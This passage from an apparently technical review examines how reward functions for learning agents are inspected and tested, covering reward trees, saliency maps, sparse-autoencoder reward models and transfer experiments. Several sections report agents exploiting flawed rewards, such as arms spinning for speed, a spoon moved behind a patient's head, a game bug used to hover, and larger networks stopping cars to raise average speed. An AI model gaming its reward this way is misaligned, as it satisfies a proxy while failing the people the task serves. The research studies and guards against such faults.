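People may still be able to spot a bad reward model by watching what it leads an agent to do. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* with 12 people and a robot arm that carried a mug across a table. The robot's reward was a weighted sum of four features: how upright the mug was, its height above the table, its distance from a laptop, and its distance from a person. The first demonstrations left the weight of one feature unclear. Participants knew all four objectives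 and gave three more demonstrations to correct the reward.

Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its current reward, and after hearing it name the feature in doubt. The researchers then learned a new reward from the old and new demonstrations together and scored it by the true value of the movements it ranked highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the score rose by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature. It fell by about the same amount without guidance (0.018) as when people had watched the robot (0.016).

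These differences are small, and the conditions favoured the explanations. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, whereas a real system would sometimes name the wrong one. They also gave the new demonstrations extra weight on that feature, which they could justify only when participants knew what to focus on. Merker and colleagues could offer such explanations because this learned reward had four named features. A neural network that scores text has no such features, so its developers would first have to find out which properties affect the score.

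### The missing test for intrinsic rewards

None of these studies asked people to read an intrinsic reward or to predict behaviour from one. The 91 per cent score for reading hand-written tables is a poor guide to how well people would do, because a table gives the same points however long the agent has been training, whereas most intrinsic rewards change with the agent's experience.

Hungry Thirsty would be a suitable test because P25's reward function and a reward for prediction error can both keep an agent at the water. Researchers could show people each reward function and ask where the agent would end up.

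## Experiments that inspect what a reward function pays for

A developer who suspects a fault in a reward function can train an agent on it and see how the agent behaves. This is slow, and any bad behaviour may be caused by the training algorithm instead. The experiments in this section examine the reward function directly, in most cases before any agent has learned from it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives another reason to do this, which is that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. A visitor to a strange city can predict that a friend heading to the airport will arrive there without knowing which turns the friend will take.

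### Diagnosing a reward network

Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce known reward functions. The training data gave the exact reward for each step of an expert's play, so it was much cleaner than human comparisons. In the simplest environment, an agent had to reach a goal block in an 11 × 11 greyscale image. The goal appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered it and 0 otherwise. The network received the images from before and after each move, and its output closely matched the true reward.

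The environment's own code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers that spot in the second. To see whether the network also used both images, Michaud and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The output depended almost entirely on the second image. They therefore guessed that the network followed a different rule, giving 1 if no goal is visible after the move and 0 if one is. In the training environment the two rules always agree, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent stands on it.

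They then tested the guess on images they had made by hand, showing situations that could not occur in that environment:

| Hand-made situation | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

These results confirmed the guess and also showed that additional goals push the output below 0. Michaud and colleagues also built a version of the environment with goals in both corners. There the network output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so it was wrong nearly everywhere. But agents trained on these outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal still brought a higher reward than anything else. The wrong rule would be harmful in an environment with an object that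 removes all the goals, because the network would reward the agent for going to that object.

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the ball's position mattered most. In the submarine game Seaquest, the score display mattered most. Seaquest updates the displayed score on the same step as the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. Breakout updates the display one step later, too late for the network to use it in this way.

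Saliency maps have a weakness specific to reward functions, which is that they don't distinguish changes in output that affect behaviour from those that don't. Doubling every reward changes every output without changing behaviour, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change behaviour completely even though the outputs change very little. The maps helped Michaud and colleagues find the rule the network followed, but didn't help them determine whether that rule would mislead an agent.

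### Simplifying a reward before reading it

A reader can get round part of this problem by adding a potential-based term to the reward function and inspecting the result. By the shaping theorem, such a term never changes the best policy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the term that makes the reward easiest to read. One of their measures of readability favours sparse rewards, with most values near zero, and the other favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The method needs only the reward function's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

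With the potential from the earlier example, the bicycle on its row of four squares earned 2 points for a move right, −4 for a move left and 91 for the final move into the goal. Adding a second potential of 97, 95, 93 and 91 on the four squares turns these rewards into 0, −2 and 0, so the reward function can now be read simply as a penalty for going left. If the second potential is 103, 99, 95 and 91 instead, a move right earns −2 and the other two moves earn 0. This version is just as sparse and has the same best policy, because every round trip still loses 2 points, but it looks like a reward for going left. Sparsity is therefore an imperfect measure of readability. Jenner and Gleave suggest producing several simplified versions and letting the user choose.

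In a 10 × 10 gridworld, Jenner and Gleave added several kinds of shaping, including random potentials, to simple reward functions, and their method recovered something close to the original each time. Reward models trained on simulated comparisons, however, still looked noisy after simplification, and models trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In a task where a car has to get up a hill, the simplified rewards were much easier to read than the originals but also noisy. Because the method had worked on rewards without errors, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably consists of real mistakes in the reward models. They also warn that one reward can be harder to learn from than another with the same best policy, so a trained agent may not behave as the simplified reward suggests.

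### Features that merely accompany success

The network that checked for a missing goal had learned something that always accompanied the reward in its training data. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens in reward learning. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated robot tasks. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons made by simulated judges with access to the true reward, then tested it on comparisons held out from training.

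| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success of agents trained on the reward model | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm's tip to a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Each reward model gave the unsuccessful agent a higher score than the successful one. The unsuccessful agents had therefore done what the models rewarded, so a failure of the training algorithm can't explain these results.

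In the first task, the agent folded its arm and spun. Saliency maps showed that the reward rose slightly with the speed of the joints, because high speed and high reward were weakly correlated in the training data. This error hardly affected the test comparisons, since no arm in them moved very fast. But spinning produced speeds far outside the data, where the small reward per unit of speed added up to more than the reward for reaching the target.

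A feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for reducing the signed distance to the mouth fitted them about as well as a reward for reducing the absolute distance. The signed distance is +10 when the spoon is ten centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 ten centimetres behind it, so the spoon gets the highest reward of the three when it is behind the mouth.

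Tien and colleagues then varied what the reward model could observe. Removing joint angles and speeds from its input made the arm task much more successful, but didn't help with feeding, where the model had misused a quantity that mattered to the task. When they hid the food from the feeding model, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping food on it. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance improved greatly once the model received a ready-made signal for whether the robot had just scratched the itch. These remedies all rely on a designer who knows what matters in the task, as hand-coding does.

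Test accuracy poorly predicted which reward models would fail. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent. Developers therefore need to know which features a reward model uses, as well as how often it agrees with the judges.

### Rewards built as trees

Restricting the form of the reward model can make the features visible. A reward tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about measurable quantities, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. The four numbers of Hungry Thirsty form such a tree, with the questions "hungry?" and "thirsty?". *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) introduced an algorithm that learns both the questions and the rewards from comparisons. It first estimates a score for each recorded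 run. It then sets each leaf's reward to an average of these scores, weighted by how long each run stayed in that leaf. The algorithm adds questions that improve the tree's fit to the scores and removes those that contribute too little.

With about 600 simulated comparisons per task, agents trained on the trees matched agents trained on the original reward in two of four tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, training succeeded on two tasks and failed on two. In one of the failures, a simulated car that had to reach a randomly placed goal sometimes drove straight ahead instead.

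Bewley and Lecue found the cause by reading the tree. Its first splits were sensible, giving the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Further down, the tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor around its starting height on the map, and inside the corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal. In the recordings the car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily, and in most successful runs it drove straight ahead. The averaging method gave part of the credit for those successes to the corridor. More balanced recordings would have removed the pattern, and the tree showed which recordings were missing.

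Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, measured how much performance agents lose when their reward function is a learned tree. They taught a simulated aircraft three manoeuvres, using 1,000 simulated comparisons for each, and the resulting trees had around 20 leaves. On a scale where an agent with the true reward loses nothing and a random one loses 100 per cent, agents trained on trees typically lost 12, 4 and 5 per cent on the three manoeuvres. The losses of agents trained on neural reward models were within 3 per cent of zero.

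In return, the researchers could trace a reward back to individual judgements. One 17-leaf tree gave a very low reward below an altitude of 50, where the true reward also had a penalty. The leaf for these altitudes contained 30 time steps from four flights. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that had entered this leaf and one that had visited the neighbouring leaf, the simulated judge preferred the second. The tree's gaps were also visible. For example, the ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20, but the tree had no split on distance below 43.3, so it could not distinguish the ideal distance from others below 43.3.

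#### Trees that read images

These trees need quantities such as distance and altitude as inputs. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) replaced the fixed questions with small learned functions that can also process images. Each function gives a probability of going left or right. The tree can output the reward of the most probable leaf or an average over all leaves. Only the single-leaf version lets a reader trace a reward to a few decisions.

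Their first test was a cart that balances a pole on a track. The true reward required the pole to stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, but in the training data the pole usually fell long before the cart reached that limit. The learned tree had four leaves and depended almost entirely on the pole's angle, with no clear boundary for the cart's position. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, since agents trained on the tree balanced the pole perfectly from the usual start and failed only when the cart began at the edge of the permitted range. A neural reward model had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown had to train an agent to discover it.

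The cost of readability depended on the task. The scores below come from agents trained on each kind of reward, using the better of two tree versions for the Atari games:

| Task | Tree, single leaf | Tree, average of leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (maximum 200) | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| Grid of handwritten digits 0–9 (% of the best return) | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| Breakout | 17 | 29 | 49 |
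| Beam Rider | 64 | 95 | 255 |

Kalra and Brown suspect that single-leaf rewards are too sparse to learn from in the harder games. The tree for the ten digits scored well but was hard to follow because it was four levels deep.

In Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships, inspecting the reward tree revealed a fault before any agent was trained. The tree gave a high reward to frames in which a shot was about to hit and none to frames with the yellow flash of an exploding enemy. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently treated every flash as a loss. Agents trained on this tree moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural network did the same, though its inner workings had not revealed the fault.

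### Programs with gaps

A person who understands the structure of a task may still not know how large each reward should be, as the Hungry Thirsty study showed. To address this, the designer in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) writes a reward program with the numbers left blank, and an algorithm fills them in from demonstrations.

In one gridworld, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program has blanks for the reward values of these events and of closing the door or dropping the key. Badly chosen values create a loop. If the agent earns 1 point for picking up the key and loses 0.5 for dropping it, it gains half a point each time it does both, without ever opening the door. The designer can rule this out with constraints, such as requiring that no event earn more than reaching the goal and that dropping an unused key carry a penalty.

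The algorithm fills the blanks by proposing numbers and working out which runs would earn a high return under them. A neural network learns to tell those runs from the expert's, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make that harder. The network only helps choose the numbers, and the finished reward is a short program.

In all three tasks Zhou and Li tried, agents learned faster with these readable programs, once completed, than with the default reward for success alone. One demonstration worked as well as ten in the two easier tasks, while the hardest needed about six. The numbers in the blanks mattered a great deal. When Zhou and Li filled them at random within the constraints, agents still did better than with the default reward in the key-and-door task. But they learned more slowly than with the default in a second task, and in the third their performance tended to decline as training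 went on. Checking only the programs' structure would not have revealed this difference. The main drawback is that the designer has to write the program, the constraints and the code that detects each event.

### Rewards with few non-zero entries

Devidze starts from a known task reward and its best policies, then looks for the reward function that gives the learner the most guidance. To keep the function small, the method allows non-zero rewards in only a fixed number of states besides the goal. It also requires that any policy that is optimal for the new function be optimal for the old one.

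Devidze tested this in a gridworld of four connected rooms with 49 squares and four actions. The original reward was 10 for leaving the goal square in the right direction and 0 for everything else. Dense potential-based shaping made learning very easy but assigned a nonzero reward to almost every square. Rewarding five chosen squares besides the goal also led to fast learning, and it left most squares without a reward. In a second task, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a goal, agents failed to learn from the original reward but succeeded with a designed reward that was similarly sparse. The designed reward included a large reward for picking up the key, which a reader can easily understand.

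A sparse reward can still be faulty. Devidze also wrote one by hand that gave +1 for the best action and −1 for any other on five important squares, such as the entrances to rooms. Agents trained on it learned poor policies, probably because an agent can collect the +1 repeatedly by stepping through a doorway and back. If no moves go wrong, one point on every second step adds up to about 10.3 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, which is more than the 10 points at the goal. Devidze's method removed the fault while keeping the same five squares. But it requires the best policy in advance, so it is more suitable for a teacher who can already solve the task than for a designer who can't.

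### Reward models for language models

Reward models for chatbots are harder to inspect because they are usually language models with billions of weights, and they output one score for a whole answer. One approach is to train the model on separate ratings for named attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and use a weighted sum of the attribute scores as the reward. The attribute scores can then show, for example, that an answer lost points for verbosity. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that each attribute score is as opaque as a single overall score, and that collecting the additional ratings is expensive.

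Their alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. They train it on text from the web so that the original activity can be reconstructed from the active features. They then attach it halfway up the language model, discard the layers above, and train the rest on ordinary human comparisons. The score is a weighted sum:

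r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the answer and wᵢ its weight. In the version built on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, M is 65,536 and at most 192 features are active for any answer. The formula has the same form as the walking robot's hand-coded reward, except that nobody chose the features.

Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activate each feature and asked another language model to describe what they had in common. Feature 58353 responds to calculations and programming and has a weight of +0.000801, so an activation of 10 adds about 0.008 to the score. Another feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. The researchers also changed the weights of a group of safety-related features. This shifted scores on the relevant examples as expected and hardly changed scores on the other data, which is stronger evidence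 of what the features mean than the descriptions alone. They report that the readable model judged answers more accurately than conventional reward models.

People still have to interpret the features. The passages that activate feature 58353 include final answers to mathematics problems and a sentence praising code for being reusable and modular. A positive weight on this feature rewards an answer for sounding technical, whether or not it is right. If technical answers in the training data also tended to be better, the weight could be the same kind of error as the arm's reward for speed. A person also can't easily check 192 contributions to a single score, or be sure that a description based on a few passages fits all the others that activate the feature.

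*SparseRM* (2025) takes a similar approach but picks out the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers. For a set of questions that tests truthfulness, the researchers looked up descriptions of the ten most prominent features in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model. Four concerned whether a statement is correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". The researchers take this as a sign that the language model already represents whether a statement is true, and that the reward model can use this. The ten also included a feature for concluding or summarising statements, which an answer could activate without being true.

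### Why a one-line intrinsic reward is hard to read

The fixed reward functions above need careful inspection only once, unlike most intrinsic rewards. The count bonus 1/√n(s) is far shorter than any of the trees, but the formula alone isn't enough to work out its value, which depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s.

Suppose two agents with this bonus live in a maze with a left and a right arm. The first has visited the left arm 99 times and never the right, and the second has done the opposite. The first agent's next visit earns a bonus of 0.1 in the left arm or 1 in the right, and the values are reversed for the second agent. If each takes the larger bonus, they go in opposite directions under the same formula. Each keeps going to its new arm for 99 visits, until both arms are equally familiar, and then begins to alternate. Someone who watched the first agent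 during those visits might conclude that the reward function favours the right arm.

The data needed to recompute a reward from a past moment depends on the type of reward. For a count bonus in the 4 × 4 version of Hungry Thirsty, 34 counts are enough. Random network distillation requires a copy of the predictor network saved at that moment. A reward for learning progress requires two saved models, an older and a newer one.

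In skill discovery, even the meaning of a skill number depends on the training run. There are 24 ways to assign four skills to four regions of a grid, one skill per region, and the reward formula scores them all equally. An agent using skill 1 may therefore earn points in the top left corner in one run and lose points there in another.

Empowerment is an exception if the agent knows how its environment works. The value of a square then depends on what the agent can do from there, so a map of the values stays correct until the environment changes. An agent that has to learn the effects of its actions will revise its estimates.

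The formula for an intrinsic reward can alone show whether the reward will eventually fade, as a count bonus does. Predicting where the agent will go next also requires knowing the learner's current state. Researchers could compute saliency maps for a saved predictor or test it on hand-made images, but the results would apply only to that copy, because the highest bonuses fall as soon as the agent explores the places that have them.

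Devidze's work on adaptive rewards illustrates the extra effort needed to inspect a reward that depends on the learner. An algorithm that knows the best policy redesigns the reward during training to suit the learner's current behavior, so the reward depends on the learner even though it is not intrinsic. In the four-room gridworld, four maps, one for each action, fully describe a fixed reward function. For the adaptive reward, Devidze drew separate maps for three learners with different starting policies, at different stages of their training.

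## Experiments that retrain agents on a fixed reward in a changed setting

Inspecting a reward function can reveal that it is wrong, but often can't show whether the error matters. For example, agents still learned well from the network that classified a missing goal as success.

To measure how well a reward function transfers, researchers freeze it, change one thing about the setting, such as the learner, the map, the dynamics or the agent's body, then train a new agent and score it on the task metric. The best experiments also train an agent on the correct reward in the new setting. If both agents do badly, the new setting is probably just harder. Many experiments also test the old policy in the new setting without further training, because a reward function that transfers no better than the policy has little advantage over it.

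### More capable learners

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) changed only the learner. They wrote nine deliberately flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks and gave each a separate task metric. Then they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest, depending on the task.

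| Task | Flaw in the reward function | Metric falls with larger networks | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic rules | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
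| Pandemic rules | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The reward for average speed shows how an abrupt change can happen. The agent controls a few cars that have to join a busy highway. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges and all 20 drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stops on the ramp and the others drive at 25, the average is 23.75, although one car never arrives. In the experiment, agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp, and average journey times rose sharply.

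In the pandemic task, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of a new wave. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the reward function left out the political damage from restricting people without visible cause. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk by giving more insulin, but at the prices Pan and colleagues used, the treatment cost more than it saved. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units.

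Checking how closely the reward function tracks the metric would not have exposed most of these flaws. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of an agent and found it was usually strongly positive, even for agents that exploited the reward. Only the reward for average speed correlated negatively with the metric. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they reported did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

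With four of the nine reward functions, the metric didn't fall as networks grew. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, agents with larger networks flew more skilfully and so scored higher on the metric too, although some agents found a bug that let them hover safely at the start. The researchers chose the nine flaws, so these proportions don't show how often ordinary reward functions fail. Network size is also an imperfect measure of capability. With the Riverraid reward that gave smooth movement too little weight, the metric didn't fall as networks grew, but with longer training it rose and then fell.

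In the sweep of 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, switching to a new learner changed how the functions ranked. Pan and colleagues found that a better learner can make the outcome worse, so a reward function that works today may fail after the learner is upgraded.

### New agents trained on an old reward model

A new agent can fail when trained on a reward model learned from human feedback, even if it is the same kind of agent as the original. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) compared the agent that trains alongside a reward model with "relearners", which start from scratch after the model is frozen. The feedback came from simulated judges whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula for the true reward, so the failures can't have come from human mistakes or from a wrong theory of how people choose.

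McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from one million to eight million steps. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, collected during that training. For each training length, they built ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. With longer training, the original agent ran better but the relearners did worse, although they used the same algorithm and settings.

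The likely cause is the choice of clips. A well-trained agent soon runs fast most of the time, so nearly all the comparisons are between good clips. The reward model then learns little about how to get from bad movement to good, which a new agent has to do first. The original agent passed through this stage while the reward model was still changing, but the relearners got only the final version.

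The second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favoured staying in the inner half, so the original agents spent most of their time there, and the reward models had little training data from the outer half. A single neural network sometimes assigned very high rewards to outer squares for which it had almost no data. Some relearners did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward.

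When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as the original agent. Averaging helps because different networks tend to make different errors where they have no data. If the errors were independent, averaging five networks would reduce their typical size to about 45 per cent (1/√5), so an unexplored square would be less likely to look better than the best known one. The original agents did about equally well with one network or five, so the benefit to relearners could not be predicted from the original agents' scores.

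The pattern in HalfCheetah did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid, where training the original agent for longer didn't harm the relearners, even though the measured distance between the learned and true rewards grew. McKinney and colleagues warn that their remedies, averaging and less training of the original agent, may not work on larger problems. There is older evidence that the failure occurs in harder tasks. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models for Atari games. Pan and colleagues recount that agents trained on them in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye eventually earned high predicted rewards and low real scores.

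McKinney and colleagues conclude that a method whose reward model can't train a new agent is really a way of learning a policy. Such a method may be enough for a developer who needs only the original agent, but not for one who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different robot.

### Terrain the designer did not consider

A hand-coded reward may fail in a new place because the designer never thought about what is there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be read in the light of the environment it was written for. They assume that

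P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in the training environment)

where the expected true return is that of the behaviour the written reward produces. The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this formula around and gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that drives over grass and dirt, with −1 for each step and nothing for lava, because the training map has none. True rewards of −10, 0 or +10 for lava would all lead to the same behaviour on that map, so the written reward is no evidence of which one is correct. On a new map, the direct route to the goal takes five steps and crosses one lava square, and a detour takes nine steps and avoids lava. The direct route is worth −15, −5 or +5, depending on the true reward for lava, and the detour is worth −9 in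 each case.

If the three values are equally likely, the direct route is worth −5 on average, so a robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. The same rule would also make the robot avoid a square full of gold if the designer hadn't thought of gold.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot could sense each type of terrain directly. It often drove through lava when it took the written reward literally, but reliably avoided lava when it used inverse reward design. In another version, two sensors always agreed during training, but on the test maps one identified lava as the target and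 the other identified it as grass. With inverse reward design, the robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

The hardest versions had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It worked less well when a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the designer's reward depended on those labels. The method then had to find a weighted sum that matched behaviour based on the labels and work out how uncertain that sum was. It needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it has to solve a planning problem for many of them. The designers were simulated, so the results don't show whether the formula describes the mistakes people make.

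In Hungry Thirsty, the method could repair a reward function from the first section. Suppose a designer tested [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1] only with the food three steps from the water, where [0, 0, 1, 1] leads to the same behaviour. Now the food is nine steps away, and these are the only two candidates. Staying at the water earns 0.45 points per step under [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1] and nothing under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Going back and forth between the food and the water earns about 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. The agent fetches the food because the worst case is then about 0.2 points per step instead of zero.

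### New dynamics and a damaged body

A reward learned from demonstrations may stop working when the dynamics change, as in the corridor with the swapped wires. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to prevent this by learning a reward that depends only on the state, not on which button the agent presses.

In their method, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to behave so that it can't. The discriminator's estimate of the chance that a step came from the expert is

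D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a in state s. If exp(f) is 0.6 and π(a | s) is 0.2, the estimate is 75 per cent. The function g is the learned reward, and the terms with h have the potential-based form. During training, h can absorb the shaping that helps explain the expert's actions. After training, the researchers discard h and keep g.

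Fu and colleagues proved that this restriction works if the true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy, and all states are linked. Two states are linked directly if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, and indirectly if a chain of such links connects them. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. They also proved the converse, that only a state-based reward can match such a true reward under all possible dynamics.

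Two experiments tested the method on larger problems. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the researchers moved the opening in the wall from the left to the right. Only the state-based reward from the new method consistently led agents to the goal. The rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

In the second experiment, a four-legged robot demonstrated running, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The original robot ran sideways, so the damaged one had to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs. Agents trained on the learned state-based reward scored 130.3 on average, about 41 per cent of the 315.5 scored by agents trained on the true reward. A policy that imitated the original runner scored −58.8. The learned reward thus still encouraged forward movement, but was less effective than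 the true reward.

Restricting the reward to depend only on states can also lower scores when the setting stays the same. On the original HalfCheetah task, the state-based version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840, perhaps because the true reward partly depends on the actions.

#### Demonstrations from several settings

More recent work uses better data instead of restricting the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm choose the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates the task. After each demonstration, the algorithm picks the dynamics that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

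Villin and colleagues created random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each training set had ten versions of an environment with the same reward but different dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they trained new policies on the learned reward under 1,000 unseen dynamics and recorded the largest loss of return.

| What the method learned | Loss when the ten versions differed evenly (× 100) | Loss when they differed unevenly (× 100) |
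|---|---|---|
| A reward, from one version | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| A copy of the expert's policy, from one version | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| A reward, from each version in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| A reward, from versions the algorithm chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one setting did worse than copying the expert, so learned rewards do not always generalise better than policies. Learning the reward from demonstrations in several settings improved the results. When the settings differed evenly, a method that learns a single robust policy from several settings also reduced its loss to 4.91, so varied data help policies too. When the settings differed unevenly, that policy's loss was 24.47, and the algorithm's choice of demonstrations clearly helped.

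In a second test with 100 mazes, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by the algorithm worked as well as 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in turn. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because the expert wanders at random in them, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same.

These tests used a simulated expert, and the algorithm was given that expert's degree of randomness. Every environment was also small enough to solve exactly, so the tests do not show that the method would work for a robot with a camera.

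Freezing an estimated reward also carries errors in the estimate into the solution for the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of using demonstrations from one environment in another. The usual way is to estimate the reward, freeze it and then solve the new environment. The alternative is to solve the equations for both environments together. They proved that this removes the part of the effect that grows in direct proportion to one kind of estimation error, and results from a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. However, the joint calculation has to be repeated for every new environment, whereas anyone can reuse a frozen reward.

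### New starting points and goals

The rules of the environment can stay the same while the agent starts from places that no demonstration covered. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, found that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can leave such an agent without guidance. In their simplest task, four demonstrations approached a central goal from different corners, forming an X. The adversarial method gave high rewards along the X and low rewards elsewhere. These rewards distinguish the expert from other agents but give an agent off the X no indication of which way to go.

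BC-IRL evaluates a reward by what an agent learns from it. The agent first updates its policy using the current reward. The algorithm then measures how far the new policy's actions are from the expert's and calculates how a small change in the reward would have reduced the difference. Because the agent explores while it learns, the reward also has to be useful in states the demonstrations don't cover. In the simple task, the method learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal from every direction.

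Szot and colleagues then used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. In the 100 demonstrations, the arm reached for goals inside a 0.2-metre cube. The researchers enlarged the cube, trained new agents on the frozen rewards, and compared them with the old policies, which received no further training.

| Side of the test cube | New agents, BC-IRL reward | New agents, adversarial reward | Old policy, BC-IRL | Old policy, adversarial |
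|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% |

The largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the original. In that cube, agents retrained on the adversarial reward did slightly worse than the policy originally trained with it, while agents retrained on the BC-IRL reward still did much better than the original BC-IRL policy. The averages come from only three training runs, and the BC-IRL results in the largest cube varied considerably.

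Part of the difference between the two rewards is how quickly agents learn from them. In the simple task, new agents trained with the adversarial reward did much better after 15 million steps than after 5 million, because they eventually found the centre of the X. They finished 0.08 from the goal on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.04 for BC-IRL after fewer than 5 million steps. Retraining results therefore depend on how long the new agents train, and a short test can make a reward seem wrong when agents just need more time to learn from it.

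### New objects and reusable stages

Robots often have to repeat a task with different objects. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) learned rewards for picking up objects, opening cabinet doors and turning taps, then used these rewards to train new agents on objects that had not been used in learning the rewards. The three kinds of task had more than 1,000 variants in total.

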